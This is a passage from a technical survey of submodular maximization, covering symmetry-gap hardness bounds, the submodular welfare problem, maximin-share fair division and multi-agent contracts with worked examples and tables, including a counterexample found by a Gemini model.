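One bound that Brunner and colleagues recover this way is for the densest k-subgraph problem, where the goal is to find k points of a graph with as many edges between them as possible. The number of edges inside a set has increasing returns, because a new point adds more edges when more of its neighbours are already in the set. The greedy guarantee therefore does not apply, and the bound rules out good approximations.

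### What changes without monotonicity

If a monotone function has no limit on the size of the set, the best choice is to take everything. Without monotonicity, even this problem is hard. Split n elements at random into two secret halves A and B. Let s now be the number of elements in S, and let u be the number from A minus the number from B. Consider

f(S) = s(n − s) + max(0, |u| − d)².

This function is submodular for the same reason as before. When S is balanced (|u| ≤ d), the function equals s(n − s), the cut function of the complete graph on the n elements, which is at most n²/4. When S = A, its value is n²/4 + (n/2 − d)², which is close to n²/2 if d is small compared with n. An algorithm that queries only balanced sets therefore gets at most about half of the best value, and finding an unbalanced set takes exponentially many queries. This is the idea behind Vondrák's bound of 1/2.

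A set that includes each element with probability 1/2 is worth at least 1/4 of the optimum on average. *Optimal universal sets for submodular functions* (2026) recounts how later algorithms raised the guarantee to 2/5 and then to the optimal 1/2. The algorithm that reaches 1/2, by Buchbinder, Feldman, Naor and Schwartz, starts with one empty set and one set containing every element. For each element in turn, it either adds the element to the first set or removes it from the second, choosing at random with probabilities proportional to the two gains and counting a negative gain as zero. At the end, both sets are the same.

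This limit of 1/2 depends on the type of query. A single demand query with all prices at zero returns the best set, as Vondrák points out. The guarantees also require that f is never negative. Adding a large enough constant to every value makes any function non-negative and leaves the best set unchanged, but it also brings the ratio of each set's value to the optimum closer to 1. Without non-negativity, deciding whether the maximum is above zero is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed ratio unless P = NP.

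### The symmetry gap

The constructions with secret groups follow a general method that Vondrák published in 2013. The method starts with a small problem in which some elements are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them changes neither the values nor the constraint. It then replaces each element with many copies and shuffles their labels. An algorithm that cannot distinguish the interchangeable elements will take about the same share of each one's copies.

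To calculate how well such an algorithm can do, let F(x) be the expected value of a random set that contains each element i independently with probability xᵢ. A solution x is symmetric if it gives interchangeable elements the same probability. The symmetry gap γ is the largest F(x) among feasible symmetric solutions divided by the largest among all feasible solutions. By Vondrák's theorem, as Feldman and Kuhnle restate it, even a randomised algorithm needs exponentially many value queries to guarantee a ratio above γ by a fixed margin. If the small problem's function is monotone, the limit also applies to monotone functions.

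Two of the earlier bounds come from very small problems:

- There are m elements, the algorithm may choose one, and any one of them is worth 1. In the best symmetric solution each element has probability 1/m, so the expected value is 1 − (1 − 1/m)^m. This gives the bound of 1 − 1/e.
- Two elements are worth 1 if exactly one of them is present, and 0 otherwise. This is the cut function of a single edge. If both have probability q, the expected value is 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1/2.

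### Lowering the ceiling to 8/17

For non-monotone functions under a matroid constraint, the lowest known ceiling had been 0.478 since 2011. Under a limit of k elements, it was 0.491 until a 2022 paper by Qi lowered it to 0.478. In October 2026, Feldman and Kuhnle lowered both ceilings to 8/17, or about 0.471.

Their small problem has ℓ blocks, each with four elements a, b, c and c′. At most one of the ℓ elements of type a may be in the set, and there is no limit on the others. We can scale the reward so that the best set gets 17 points:

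- 5 points if the chosen a is present and the b in its block is absent;
- 6/ℓ points for each block that contains a or b but not both c and c′;
- 6/ℓ points for each block that contains exactly one of c and c′.

The best set gets all 17 points by taking a but not b in one block, b in all the other blocks, and c in every block. A symmetric solution must include b with the same probability in every block. Its value is linear in that probability, so always including b or never including it is best.

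| Reward | Best set | Symmetric, without b | Symmetric, with every b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a without b | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| a or b, with c or c′ missing | 6 | almost 0 | 5.33 |
| exactly one of c and c′ | 6 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Total | 17 | about 8 | 8 |

The best probability for c and c′ is 1/2 without b and 1/3 with every b. Both options give 8 points out of 17 when ℓ is large, and Feldman and Kuhnle chose the weights 5, 6 and 6 to make this maximum as low as possible.

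Feldman and Kuhnle state that no subexponential-time algorithm can beat 8/17. This does not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because each query takes at least one step, so exponentially many queries take exponential time.

### How close the guarantee now is

Both the guarantee and the ceiling have changed since. Kulik, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *If it is Good Then Drop it*, still describe 0.401 as the best guarantee under a matroid constraint, after a series of small improvements on 1/e ≈ 0.368. Aggarwal and Lu (2026), in *Geometry-Dependent Online and Offline Approximation for Non-Monotone DR-Submodular Maximization*, raised it to 4/9. They also lowered the ceiling slightly below 8/17, using a small problem with a fourth kind of reward that carries about 4% of the weight. Aggarwal and Du (2026), in *A (2√3 − 3)-Approximation for Online and Offline Non-Monotone DR-Submodular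 Maximization*, then raised the guarantee again:

| Result | Guarantee | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2026 | 0.401 | 0.478 |
| Feldman and Kuhnle | | 0.4706 |
| Aggarwal and Lu | 0.4444 | 0.4704 |
| Aggarwal and Du | 0.4641 | |

The gap has shrunk from 0.077 to about 0.006. The two new algorithms assign a probability to each element and improve them step by step. Before choosing a set, they lower every probability, because including too many elements can reduce the value of a non-monotone function. Aggarwal and Lu replace each probability r with r/(1 + r). Aggarwal and Du use r/(b + r) with b = √3/2 for probabilities above about 0.134, and 1 − e^(−r) for smaller ones.

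The constant b balances two difficult cases. One simple cut function limits the guarantee to 4b/(1 + 2b)², which falls as b grows, and another limits it to b/(1 + b), which rises. Both limits equal 2√3 − 3 ≈ 0.4641 at b = √3/2. Aggarwal and Du prove that no other rule for lowering the probabilities can do better in this kind of proof, so closing the remaining gap by raising the guarantee will take a different method.

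The ceiling of 0.4704 comes from problems where k is a small share of n. For larger groups, Aggarwal and Lu guarantee 0.48 if k is a quarter of n, and 1/2 if k is at least half of n. The 1/2 guarantee is optimal because the hidden half A in the earlier construction has n/2 elements.

The loss from non-monotonicity is larger if elements arrive one at a time and the algorithm must maintain a good group throughout, with only a bounded number of changes at each arrival. Aggarwal (2026) proves in *Tight Bounds for Non-Monotone Submodular Maximization under a Cardinality Constraint* that the best ratio is then 1/4, compared with 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586 for monotone functions and polynomially many queries. This limit holds even if the algorithm knows the whole function and the arrival order in advance, because later elements can make the current group nearly worthless and the restriction on changes prevents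 the algorithm from replacing it fast enough.

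## Dividing items among several agents

The submodular welfare problem is to divide m items among n agents, giving each item to at most one agent, to maximize the total reward f₁(S₁) + … + fₙ(Sₙ). Here Sᵢ is the set of items agent i receives, and fᵢ is agent i's reward function, which is monotone and submodular with fᵢ(∅) = 0. If every agent is unit-demand, this is the assignment problem, which efficient algorithms solve exactly. For submodular rewards in general, the problem is NP-hard, and the fraction of the maximum total that an algorithm can guarantee depends on the queries it can make.

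### Giving each item to the agent who gains most

A greedy algorithm goes through the items in any order and gives each one to the agent whose reward it raises most. This takes mn value queries and always reaches at least half of the best total.

To prove this, let S₁, …, Sₙ be the greedy division, with total W, and let O₁, …, Oₙ be a best division, with total W*. Let g(j) be the amount that item j added to the total when the greedy algorithm assigned it. The g(j) add up to W.

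1. Suppose j is in Oᵢ. The algorithm could have given j to agent i, so g(j) is at least what j would have added to agent i's set at that moment. That set later grew to Sᵢ, so g(j) ≥ fᵢ(j | Sᵢ) by diminishing returns.
2. Adding this up over the items in Oᵢ gives at least fᵢ(Sᵢ ∪ Oᵢ) − fᵢ(Sᵢ), because fᵢ is submodular. This is at least fᵢ(Oᵢ) − fᵢ(Sᵢ), because fᵢ is monotone.
3. Adding this up over all agents gives W ≥ W* − W, so W ≥ W*/2.

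An example with two unit-demand agents shows that the algorithm can do this badly. Agent A values items a and b at 1 each, and agent B values only a, also at 1. If a comes first, there is a tie, and the algorithm may give a to A. Item b then adds nothing for either agent, so the total is 1. The best division gives b to A and a to B, for a total of 2. If A values a at slightly more than 1, there is no tie, and the algorithm still gives a to A.

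### Pairs of items and agents

The welfare problem is a case of maximising one submodular function under a matroid constraint. Buchbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *Online Submodular Maximization*, write out the translation. The new elements are pairs (j, i), which mean "item j goes to agent i". A set S of pairs has the value

f(S) = f₁(items paired with agent 1) + … + fₙ(items paired with agent n).

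The function f is monotone and submodular because it is a sum of monotone submodular functions. The pairs that contain the same item form one category, and a set may include at most one pair from each category. This constraint is a partition matroid. The example with A and B has four pairs in two categories.

The greedy algorithm for items is then the greedy algorithm for this matroid, except that it takes the categories in a fixed order. As Vondrák points out, its guarantee of 1/2 therefore also follows from a 1978 result on matroids by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher.

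### The multilinear extension and continuous greedy

In the example, the greedy algorithm goes wrong by committing all of item a to A at once. Vondrák's continuous greedy algorithm instead assigns each item in small portions of probability. To measure the value of such a partial assignment, it uses the function F(x) from the symmetry gap, the expected value of a random set that contains each element e independently with probability xₑ:

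F(x) = Σ_S f(S) · ∏_{e ∈ S} xₑ · ∏_{e ∉ S} (1 − xₑ).

F is called the multilinear extension of f because it is linear in each xₑ when the others stay fixed. The sum has one term for every set, so in practice the algorithm estimates F by sampling random sets.

In the example, let A get a with probability p and b with probability q, and let B get a with probability r. Then F = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) + r, since A gains 1 if it gets at least one item.

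The continuous greedy algorithm for the welfare problem works as follows:

1. Start with all probabilities at zero.
2. For each item and each agent, estimate how much the item would add on average to the agent's current random set.
3. For each item, find the agent for whom this average is largest, and raise that agent's probability of getting the item by a small step δ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each item's probabilities add up to 1. Then give each item to one agent at random with these probabilities, independently of the other items.

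If δ = 0.1 in the example and the first tie again goes the wrong way, A has each item with probability 0.1 after one step. Item a would now add 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81 to A's expected reward but 1 to B's, so the algorithm gives the next portion of a to B. It also gives B every later portion of a, while A gets all of b. The expected total is 1.9, compared with 1 for the ordinary greedy algorithm, and smaller steps bring it closer to 2.

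The random choice in step 4 does not lower the total reward on average, because each agent receives each item independently of the other items, as in the definition of F, and the total is the sum of the agents' rewards. Other matroids require a more careful rounding method to turn probabilities into an allowed set.

The proof of the guarantee treats the process as running continuously from time 0 to 1. Let O be the set of pairs in a best division. By lines 1 to 3 of the proof for choosing k elements, the average marginal values of the pairs in O sum to at least f(O) − F. O contains one pair for each item, and the algorithm raises each item's pair with the largest average marginal value. So F grows at a rate of at least f(O) − F, as in the analysis of elements that arrive in random order, and reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum. The step size and the sampling add an error that can be made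 arbitrarily small.

No algorithm can do better by any fixed margin with a polynomial number of value queries. An example is n agents who all have the function with secret groups from the previous section, with n groups. The best division gives each agent one complete group, worth 1. An algorithm that cannot find the groups gives each agent about 1/n of every group, which is worth only 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. Vondrák proved this limit for agents who all have the same reward function, a case where giving each item to a random agent guarantees 1 − 1/e without any queries.

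### What demand queries add

Feige and Vondrák (2010), in *The Submodular Welfare Problem with Demand Queries*, used demand queries to get slightly beyond 1 − 1/e.

Their algorithm starts from the configuration LP, a linear program that assigns a probability y(i, S) to each agent i and bundle S. Each agent's probabilities add up to at most 1. For each item, the probabilities of all bundles containing it, summed over all agents, also add up to at most 1. The program maximises the sum of y(i, S) · fᵢ(S). It has n · 2ᵐ variables but only n + m constraints of these two kinds. Its dual has a price pⱼ for each item and a surplus uᵢ for each agent, and requires that no bundle be worth more than uᵢ to agent i after subtracting the prices of its items. One demand query checks this for all of an agent's bundles at once, so an algorithm can solve the program with a polynomial number of demand queries.

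The program's solution is usually fractional, so the algorithm has to convert it into an actual division. It draws a tentative bundle for each agent with the probabilities from the program, then settles conflicts over items that several agents have drawn. Suppose two agents each draw an item with probability 1/2, and a fair coin toss decides who gets it if both draw it. An agent who has drawn the item then keeps it with probability 3/4. If the probabilities are instead 0.8 and 0.2, the agent who draws the item less often wins a conflict with probability 0.8, and each agent keeps a drawn item with probability 0.84.

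Each of the n agents keeps an item it draws with probability at least 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. If an agent with a submodular reward keeps each item of a bundle with probability q, it keeps at least a fraction q of the bundle's value on average. This proves the guarantee of 1 − 1/e, and shows that the hard case is when every agent draws every item with probability 1/n. If n is large, about 1/e of the items then go to nobody. Handing these out afterwards does not always help, so Feige and Vondrák draw two bundles for each agent and combine parts of them. Their guarantee is 1 − 1/e + ε, where ε is around 10⁻¹², or 10⁻⁵ in a more technical version of the proof.

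They also proved that reaching more than some constant share below 1 is NP-hard, even if each agent cares about only a fixed number of items. Such an agent can list all its values and answer any reasonable query immediately, so the difficulty comes from coordinating the agents, and a stronger type of query would not remove it. Chakrabarty and Goel later showed that reaching more than 15/16 is NP-hard with demand queries.

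Demand queries may be hard to answer. *Data Auctions for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Han, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2025) studies a seller who divides a database among AI companies, whose systems look up documents to support their answers. Each data point can go to only one company. A company's reward is a coverage function, in which a data point also covers others that are similar enough to it. Answering a demand query for this function is NP-hard, and so is finding the best division, even with two companies. Because the coverage function has a short description, Han and colleagues can use a smaller linear program, without demand queries, to reach a 1 − 1/e approximation for any number of companies.

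### Exact division with gross substitutes

If all the rewards satisfy gross substitutes, an auction like the one for unit-demand agents finds an optimal division. Prices start at zero. An agent who wants more items at the current prices can take them from their holders by paying ε more for each. The holder who loses an item still wants the others, because their prices have not changed. An item therefore stays sold once an agent buys it, and unsold items keep a price of zero.

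When no agent wants to bid again, each holds a favourite bundle, up to a loss of at most ε per item. As with unit-demand agents, the sum of all surpluses and prices is an upper bound on the value of any division, up to an error of mε. The auction's division is therefore within mε of the optimum, and it is optimal if all values are whole numbers and ε is less than 1/m.

The same bound applies to every solution of the configuration LP, since the LP only averages over bundles. So for gross substitutes, the LP's optimum equals the value of the best division. The greedy demand algorithm answers the demand queries using value queries, so value queries are enough to find this optimum in polynomial time. For other submodular rewards, the LP's optimum can be higher than the value of any division. Feige and Vondrák give an example where the best division reaches only about 78% of the optimum.

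Assigning items greedily one at a time can miss the best total even when every agent's rewards satisfy gross substitutes. Agents A and B are unit-demand, so their rewards satisfy gross substitutes, but the greedy algorithm reaches only half of their best total.

### Items that arrive one at a time

In the online version, items arrive one by one, and the algorithm must permanently assign each item before it sees the next. An advertising exchange faces this problem when it assigns page views to advertisers. The unchanged greedy algorithm still guarantees at least half the optimal total reward, because its proof holds for any order of items.

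No deterministic algorithm that must assign each item as it arrives can guarantee more than half the value of the best division. Suppose two unit-demand agents both value the first item at 1. Whichever agent gets it, the second item is worth 1 to that agent and 0 to the other. The algorithm achieves a total value of at most 1, while the best division is worth 2.

Flipping a coin for the first item would give 1.5 on average, and randomised algorithms beat 1/2 for some special cases, such as online matching. But for submodular rewards in general, Korula, Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam (2017), in *Online Submodular Welfare Maximization*, cite a proof by Kapralov, Post and Vondrák that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1/2 against a worst-case order, unless NP = RP. RP is the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve with errors in only one direction, and most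 researchers believe it is smaller than NP.

The greedy algorithm does better if the items arrive in random order. For the agents A and B, there is a 1/2 chance that item b comes first, in which case the algorithm finds the best division. Its average total is therefore at least 1.5, or 3/4 of the optimum. Korula and colleagues proved that the average is always at least 0.5052 of the optimum, which was the first guarantee in this setting to exceed 1/2 by a fixed margin for any number of items.

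Buchbinder and colleagues gave a shorter proof and raised the guarantee to 0.5096. They show that after assigning a fraction x of the items, the greedy algorithm has on average at least x − x²/2 of the optimum. This is 49.5% after 90% of the items, so the last tenth only has to add more than 0.5% of the optimum to beat 1/2. They then show that it does, because the last items are a random sample and some of them must still be valuable.

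It is unknown whether the greedy algorithm reaches 1 − 1/e for the welfare problem when items arrive in random order. It does not reach 1 − 1/e for general submodular functions under a partition matroid, since Buchbinder and colleagues give an example where it reaches only 19/33, or about 0.576.

The online problem is much harder when each item takes up space and each agent has limited capacity. *Submodular Welfare Maximization with Budget Constraints in the Random-Order Model* (2026) gives the first algorithm with a constant ratio for this version, guaranteeing about 1/14.85 of the optimum.

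### The refuted conjecture

Korula and colleagues also stated a conjecture that would have raised the random-order guarantee to 0.567. Given a random order of the items, we can move one item to the end, or leave it in place and add a copy of it at the end. The conjecture was that, averaged over all orders and summed over all items, the copies add no more value than the moved items. One might expect this because a copy adds nothing for the agent who already has the original.

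The conjecture is false. Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, report that one of Google's Gemini models refuted it. Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam, two of the three authors of the conjecture, wrote this part of the paper. They gave the model the original paper and asked it to find an open question there and solve it. The model picked the conjecture and constructed a counterexample with two agents and three items:

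| Items | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 15.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 25.3 |
| Agent 2 | 10 | 7 | 11 | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 |

Both functions are monotone and submodular. Items a and b each add 5.1 when moved to the end, and item c adds 10.1, whatever the order of the other two items. These three amounts sum to 20.3.

For copies, the sum depends on the order. If the items arrive as a, b, c, the greedy algorithm gives a and c to agent 1 and b to agent 2. A copy of a would then add 10 for agent 2, a copy of b 5.1 for agent 1, and a copy of c 9 for agent 2, for a sum of 24.1. The order b, a, c gives 18.1, and the other four orders give 20.1 each. The average over the six orders is about 20.43, more than 20.3.

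The counterexample rules out this way of proving the 0.567 ratio, but the greedy algorithm might still reach it.

### Fair shares

A division that maximizes total reward can leave some agents with nothing. One way to judge fairness is the maximin share, which Eric Budish introduced in 2011. An agent's maximin share is the largest reward it can secure by dividing the items into n bundles, one per agent, and receiving the bundle it values least. For example, suppose there are two agents, and one has an additive reward that values three items at 9, 8 and 2. Its best split puts the first item in one bundle and the other two in the second, for values of 9 and 10, so its maximin share is 9.

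If all agents have the same reward function, some division gives everyone their full share. If their functions differ, this may be impossible, even for three agents with additive rewards. Researchers therefore study what fraction of their share all agents can get at the same time.

For additive rewards, a simple procedure guarantees each agent at least half of their share. If a single item is worth at least half of an agent's share, that agent takes it and leaves. This does not lower the other agents' shares, because it removes an item from at most one bundle in each agent's own split and leaves enough intact bundles for the remaining agents. The remaining items go into a bag one by one until some agent values the bag at half a share or more. That agent takes the bag and leaves, and the procedure starts a new one. Each remaining agent values the bag that was taken at less than a full share,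 because the last item and the contents before it were each worth less than half a share. All the items together are worth at least one share per agent, so they do not run out before everyone has received enough.

This argument fails for submodular rewards, because all the items together may be worth no more than one share. Feige and Fine (2026), in *Simultaneous EF1 and approximate MMS allocations for submodular valuations*, give an example that, for three agents, has nine items in a three-by-three grid. The first agent's reward is the number of rows in which it has an item. Each column is worth 3 to this agent, so its share is 3, and the whole grid is also worth 3. If each agent gets one row, the first agent's reward is only 1, but it does not envy the others because each of their rows is also worth 1 to it. With n agents and an n-by-n grid, a division without envy can leave an agent with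 only 1/n of its share.

*Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* (Ghodsi, Haji Aghayi and colleagues, 2017) proved that agents with submodular rewards can always get 1/3 of their shares, and that no guarantee above 3/4 is possible. An example with two agents and four items shows this upper limit. Both agents value each item alone at 2 and any three or four items at 4. The first agent values {a, b} and {c, d} at 4, and the second values {a, c} and {b, d} at 4. Each agent values every other pair at 3. Both functions are submodular, and both shares are 4. If each agent gets two items, at least one agent gets only 3. If one agent gets a single item, that agent gets only 2.

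*Maximin Share Guarantees for Few Agents with Subadditive Valuations* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2025) shows that three agents with submodular rewards cannot be guaranteed more than 2/3 of their maximin shares, a lower limit than was previously known. It also proves that up to four agents can always get at least half of their shares, even if their rewards are only subadditive. This is easy to show for two agents. One agent splits the items into two bundles that are each worth at least its share, and the other picks the bundle it prefers, which is worth at least half of what it would get from all the items.

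For any number of submodular agents, the best guarantee is 10/27, or about 0.370, by Ben Uziahu and Feige. *Cycle Cancellation for Submodular Fractional Allocations and Applications* (2025) notes that this came from a greedy algorithm, while the earlier 1/3 came from local search. Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward Constant-Factor Maximin Share Guarantees for Subadditive Valuations*, still list 10/27 as the latest result in November 2026, and improve the guarantees for the two broader classes:

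| Rewards | Guaranteed fraction of the share | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 7/9 ≈ 0.778 | 20/21 ≈ 0.952 |
| Submodular | 10/27 ≈ 0.370 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| XOS | 5/16 ≈ 0.313 | 1/2 |
| Subadditive | 1/(8 + 8 log* n) | 1/2 |

Here log* n is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. It is at most 5 for any realistic number of agents, but it grows without limit as n increases, so whether subadditive agents can always get a constant fraction is still open.

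Ezra and Garbuz (2026) established the ceiling for additive rewards in *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations*, using an example with four agents and eleven items. But Feige and Grinberg (2026) proved in *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents* that the fraction of the maximin share every additive agent can get approaches 1 as the number of agents grows.

Feige and Fine proved that items can always be divided among submodular agents so that everyone gets at least 0.142 of their share and no agent prefers another's bundle once a suitable item is removed from it. In their method, each agent first picks a favourite item. The remaining items are then given out in random order, each to an agent whom nobody envies. If there is no such agent, some agents form a circle in which each envies the next, and each takes the next agent's bundle. This is repeated until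 there is an agent whom nobody envies.

Other fairness goals combine the agents' rewards into one number. Chen, Feng and colleagues study two of them in *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (2026). The first is the reward of the worst-off agent. Their algorithm for submodular agents comes within a factor of order √n of the optimum, and getting within any constant factor below 2 is NP-hard even for additive agents. The second is Nash social welfare, the geometric mean of the agents' rewards. It is zero if any agent gets nothing, and doubling all of one agent's values does not change which division is best. For submodular agents, an earlier algorithm comes within a factor of about 3.56 of the best geometric mean, and getting within any constant factor below e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58 is NP-hard.

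## Paying a team from a shared reward

In the earlier problems, elements were free or had a fixed price. If the elements are people whose effort nobody can observe, each person's price depends on who else is on the team. A principal who wants a particular team has to promise every member enough of the reward to make working worthwhile. Under diminishing returns, the share each member needs never falls, and often rises, as the team grows.

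### The work-or-shirk model

A principal owns a project that is worth 1 to her if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Each of n agents decides whether to work or shirk. Working costs agent i an amount cᵢ ≥ 0, and shirking costs nothing. If S is the set of agents who work, the project succeeds with probability f(S), which is also the expected reward because success is worth 1. As before, f is monotone and f(∅) = 0. In *Multi-Agent Contracts*, Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2022) set up this model for general reward functions, building on work by Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan.

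The principal sees only whether the project succeeds. She offers agent i a contract that pays a share αᵢ of the reward if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Paying for failure would not help her. Working changes an agent's expected pay only by making success more likely, so the incentive to work depends only on the difference between the payments for success and failure.

An agent with a share collects it after a success even if they shirked, so they may prefer to rely on the others' work. A contract supports a team S if, when exactly the agents in S work, no agent gains by changing their own decision. Economists call such a set of decisions a pure Nash equilibrium. If a contract supports several teams, the principal in this model can pick the one she likes best.

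Every contract supports at least one team. Agents without a share can simply shirk. When another agent i starts or stops working, their payoff changes by αᵢ times the change in

f(S) − Σ cⱼ/αⱼ, where the sum runs over all j in S.

If S maximises this expression, no agent gains by switching. A demand query with price cⱼ/αⱼ for each agent j returns such a set.

### The smallest share that makes an agent work

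Suppose the principal wants exactly the agents in S to work. An agent i in S expects αᵢ · f(S) − cᵢ from working and αᵢ · f(S ∖ {i}) from shirking, where S ∖ {i} is the team without i. Working is at least as good if αᵢ · f(i | S ∖ {i}) ≥ cᵢ, so the smallest sufficient share is

αᵢ = cᵢ / f(i | S ∖ {i}).

Agents outside S get no share and shirk. The principal keeps the rest of the reward, so her expected profit is

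g(S) = (1 − Σ cᵢ / f(i | S ∖ {i})) · f(S), where the sum runs over all i in S.

If an agent with a positive cost adds nothing to the rest of the team, no share is large enough, so no contract supports S. Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen (2024) point out in *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* that the formula may look backwards, since the agents who make the least difference need the largest shares. They need large shares because they lose little by shirking, and the principal may do better to leave them out.

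### Profit can lose both properties of the reward

Even if f is monotone and submodular, g may be neither. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues give an example with two agents who each have a cost of 0.25. The project succeeds with probability 0.5 if one agent works and 0.75 if both do. One agent working alone needs a share of 0.5, which leaves the principal a profit of 0.25. If both work, each adds only 0.25 to the probability of success and needs a share of 1. The shares then total twice the reward, and the principal's profit is −0.75.

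To see that g may not be submodular, take three identical agents who each have a cost of 0.01:

| Agents who work | Chance of success | Marginal value of each | Share of each | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

Adding the second agent lowers the profit by 0.01 because the first agent's share rises from 0.02 to 0.10. Adding the third agent leaves the other shares unchanged and raises the profit by 0.01.

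The greedy guarantee of 1 − 1/e therefore does not apply to profit, and greedy can do very badly. In the earlier example of a total capped at 1, suppose the large element is an agent who can complete the project alone at a cost of 0.98, and the 100 small ones are agents who work for free and add 0.01 each. Greedy again picks the large one first, for a profit of 0.02. It then stops, because adding any other agent would raise the first agent's share to about 0.99 and halve the profit. The 100 free agents together would earn the principal a profit of 1.

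### Unit-demand rewards: hire one agent

Under a unit-demand reward, agent i working alone succeeds with probability vᵢ, and a team is only as good as its best member. In a team of two or more, everyone except the best member adds nothing. Dropping the others keeps the reward the same and raises the marginal value of the best member, whose share then falls or stays the same. The principal therefore needs only one agent, and her profit from agent i is

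g({i}) = (1 − cᵢ/vᵢ) · vᵢ = vᵢ − cᵢ.

The principal subtracts each agent's cost from their chance of success and hires the agent with the largest difference, or nobody if no difference is positive. If the chances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 and the costs are 0.5, 0.3 and 0, the differences are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, so she hires the second agent. The same calculation answers a demand query with the costs as prices. The principal loses no money here by being unable to observe effort, because the agent's expected pay equals the cost of working.

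### Uniform k-demand rewards: try each team size

With a uniform k-demand reward, f(S) = v · min(|S|, k). In a team of more than k agents, nobody adds anything, so the principal never needs more than k. In a team of m ≤ k agents, everyone adds v and agent i needs a share of cᵢ/v. The profit is

(1 − Σ cᵢ/v) · vm = m · (v − Σ cᵢ).

For each m, the m cheapest agents are the best choice. The principal can sort the agents by cost, compute the profit for every size up to k and take the largest. For v = 0.2, k = 3 and costs of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08:

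| Team size | Chance of success | Total share | Profit | Reward minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

She hires two agents. If she could observe effort, she would hire all three, reimburse their costs and earn the amounts in the last column. In a team of m, an agent's expected pay is (cᵢ/v) · vm, or m times the agent's cost, so adding an agent also raises everyone else's expected pay. If the m cheapest agents have a total cost of C, adding the next one, with cost c, is profitable only if v > C + (m + 1) · c. For the third agent, the right side is 0.06 + 3 · 0.08 = 0.30, which is more than v = 0.2.

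The welfare of the whole group, including the principal, is the reward minus the costs. Aharoni and colleagues prove that, for submodular rewards, the principal's best profit is at least a fifth of the highest welfare that any team whose shares add up to at most 1 can reach. They also show that this fraction can be close to a quarter. Suppose 100 agents each add 0.01 to the reward at a cost of 0.0001. If all of them work, the welfare is 0.99, but each needs a share of 0.01, so nothing is left for the principal. Her best team has 50 agents and earns her 0.25.

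### Matroid ranks: shares that do not depend on the team

Profit is easier to maximize when an agent's share does not depend on the rest of the team. Under a weighted matroid rank function, the principal can always choose an independent set without losing profit, because replacing a team with its heaviest independent subset leaves the reward unchanged and raises nobody's share. In an independent set, agent i adds their weight wᵢ to the reward, so they need a share of cᵢ/wᵢ whoever else is in the set.

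Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even for additive rewards, where a team's reward is the sum of its agents' weights. Suppose the weights add up to 1 and each agent's cost is wᵢ². Each agent then needs a share wᵢ of the reward, so a team with total weight x yields a profit of (1 − x) · x. This profit reaches its maximum of 1/4 only at x = 1/2, so finding the best team would determine whether the agents can be split into two groups of equal weight. That is the Partition problem, which is NP-hard. Feldman recalls that the original hardness proof for additive rewards used Partition.

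In September 2026, Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani worked out how close an efficient algorithm can get for several classes between additive and submodular. For weighted ranks of partition matroids, where each category of agents has its own limit, they give an FPTAS. It resembles a standard method for packing a knapsack:

1. Guess the largest weight b in the best team, by trying every agent's weight.
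2. Round each weight down to a multiple of εb/r, where r is the size of the largest independent set.
3. Go through the agents one category at a time and record, for every possible rounded total, the smallest total share that reaches it.
4. Return the most profitable team found.

Rounding loses at most εb/r per agent, or εb in total, which is at most ε times the best team's reward. The running time is proportional to n²r³/ε.

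For general matroids, Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani instead limit the agents' total share and look for the heaviest independent set within that limit, a problem that already had an EPTAS. Their algorithm tries limits that leave the principal 1 − ε/3 of the reward, then (1 − ε/3)², and so on. It needs few limits because either a single agent is nearly as good as the best team, or the best team leaves the principal at least about ε/3 of the reward. If she kept less than that, dropping some agent would increase her share by a larger factor than it reduced the reward. With ε = 0.1, about 100 limits are enough.

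The paper also proves that no FPTAS exists for general matroids, again using the squared costs. The proof scales the weights so that the profit is exactly 1/4 if the matroid has an independent set of full size with a given whole-number weight. If it has none, the profit is at most 1/4 − 1/(4R²), where R is a whole number that grows with the weights. An FPTAS could detect this difference in time polynomial in R, but an earlier lower bound on the number of queries rules out any algorithm that fast. An EPTAS does not conflict with this bound, because its running time may grow exponentially as ε shrinks.

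### OXS rewards: encoding a cut in the shares

With OXS rewards, removing one agent can cause others to move between slots, so an agent's share can depend on the whole team. Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani use this dependence to encode Max-Cut on graphs where every point has three edges. Max-Cut is the problem of splitting a graph's points into two sides with as many edges as possible between them.

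Each point u has two agents, u₀ and u₁, which put u on side 0 and side 1 respectively when included in the team. Either agent can fill u's slot for 1 unit. Each edge has two more agents, called detectors, and each detector is worth 3 units in its own slot. If the edge joins u and w, either u₁ or w₀ can instead fill the first detector's slot for 2 units, and either u₀ or w₁ can fill the second detector's slot, also for 2 units.

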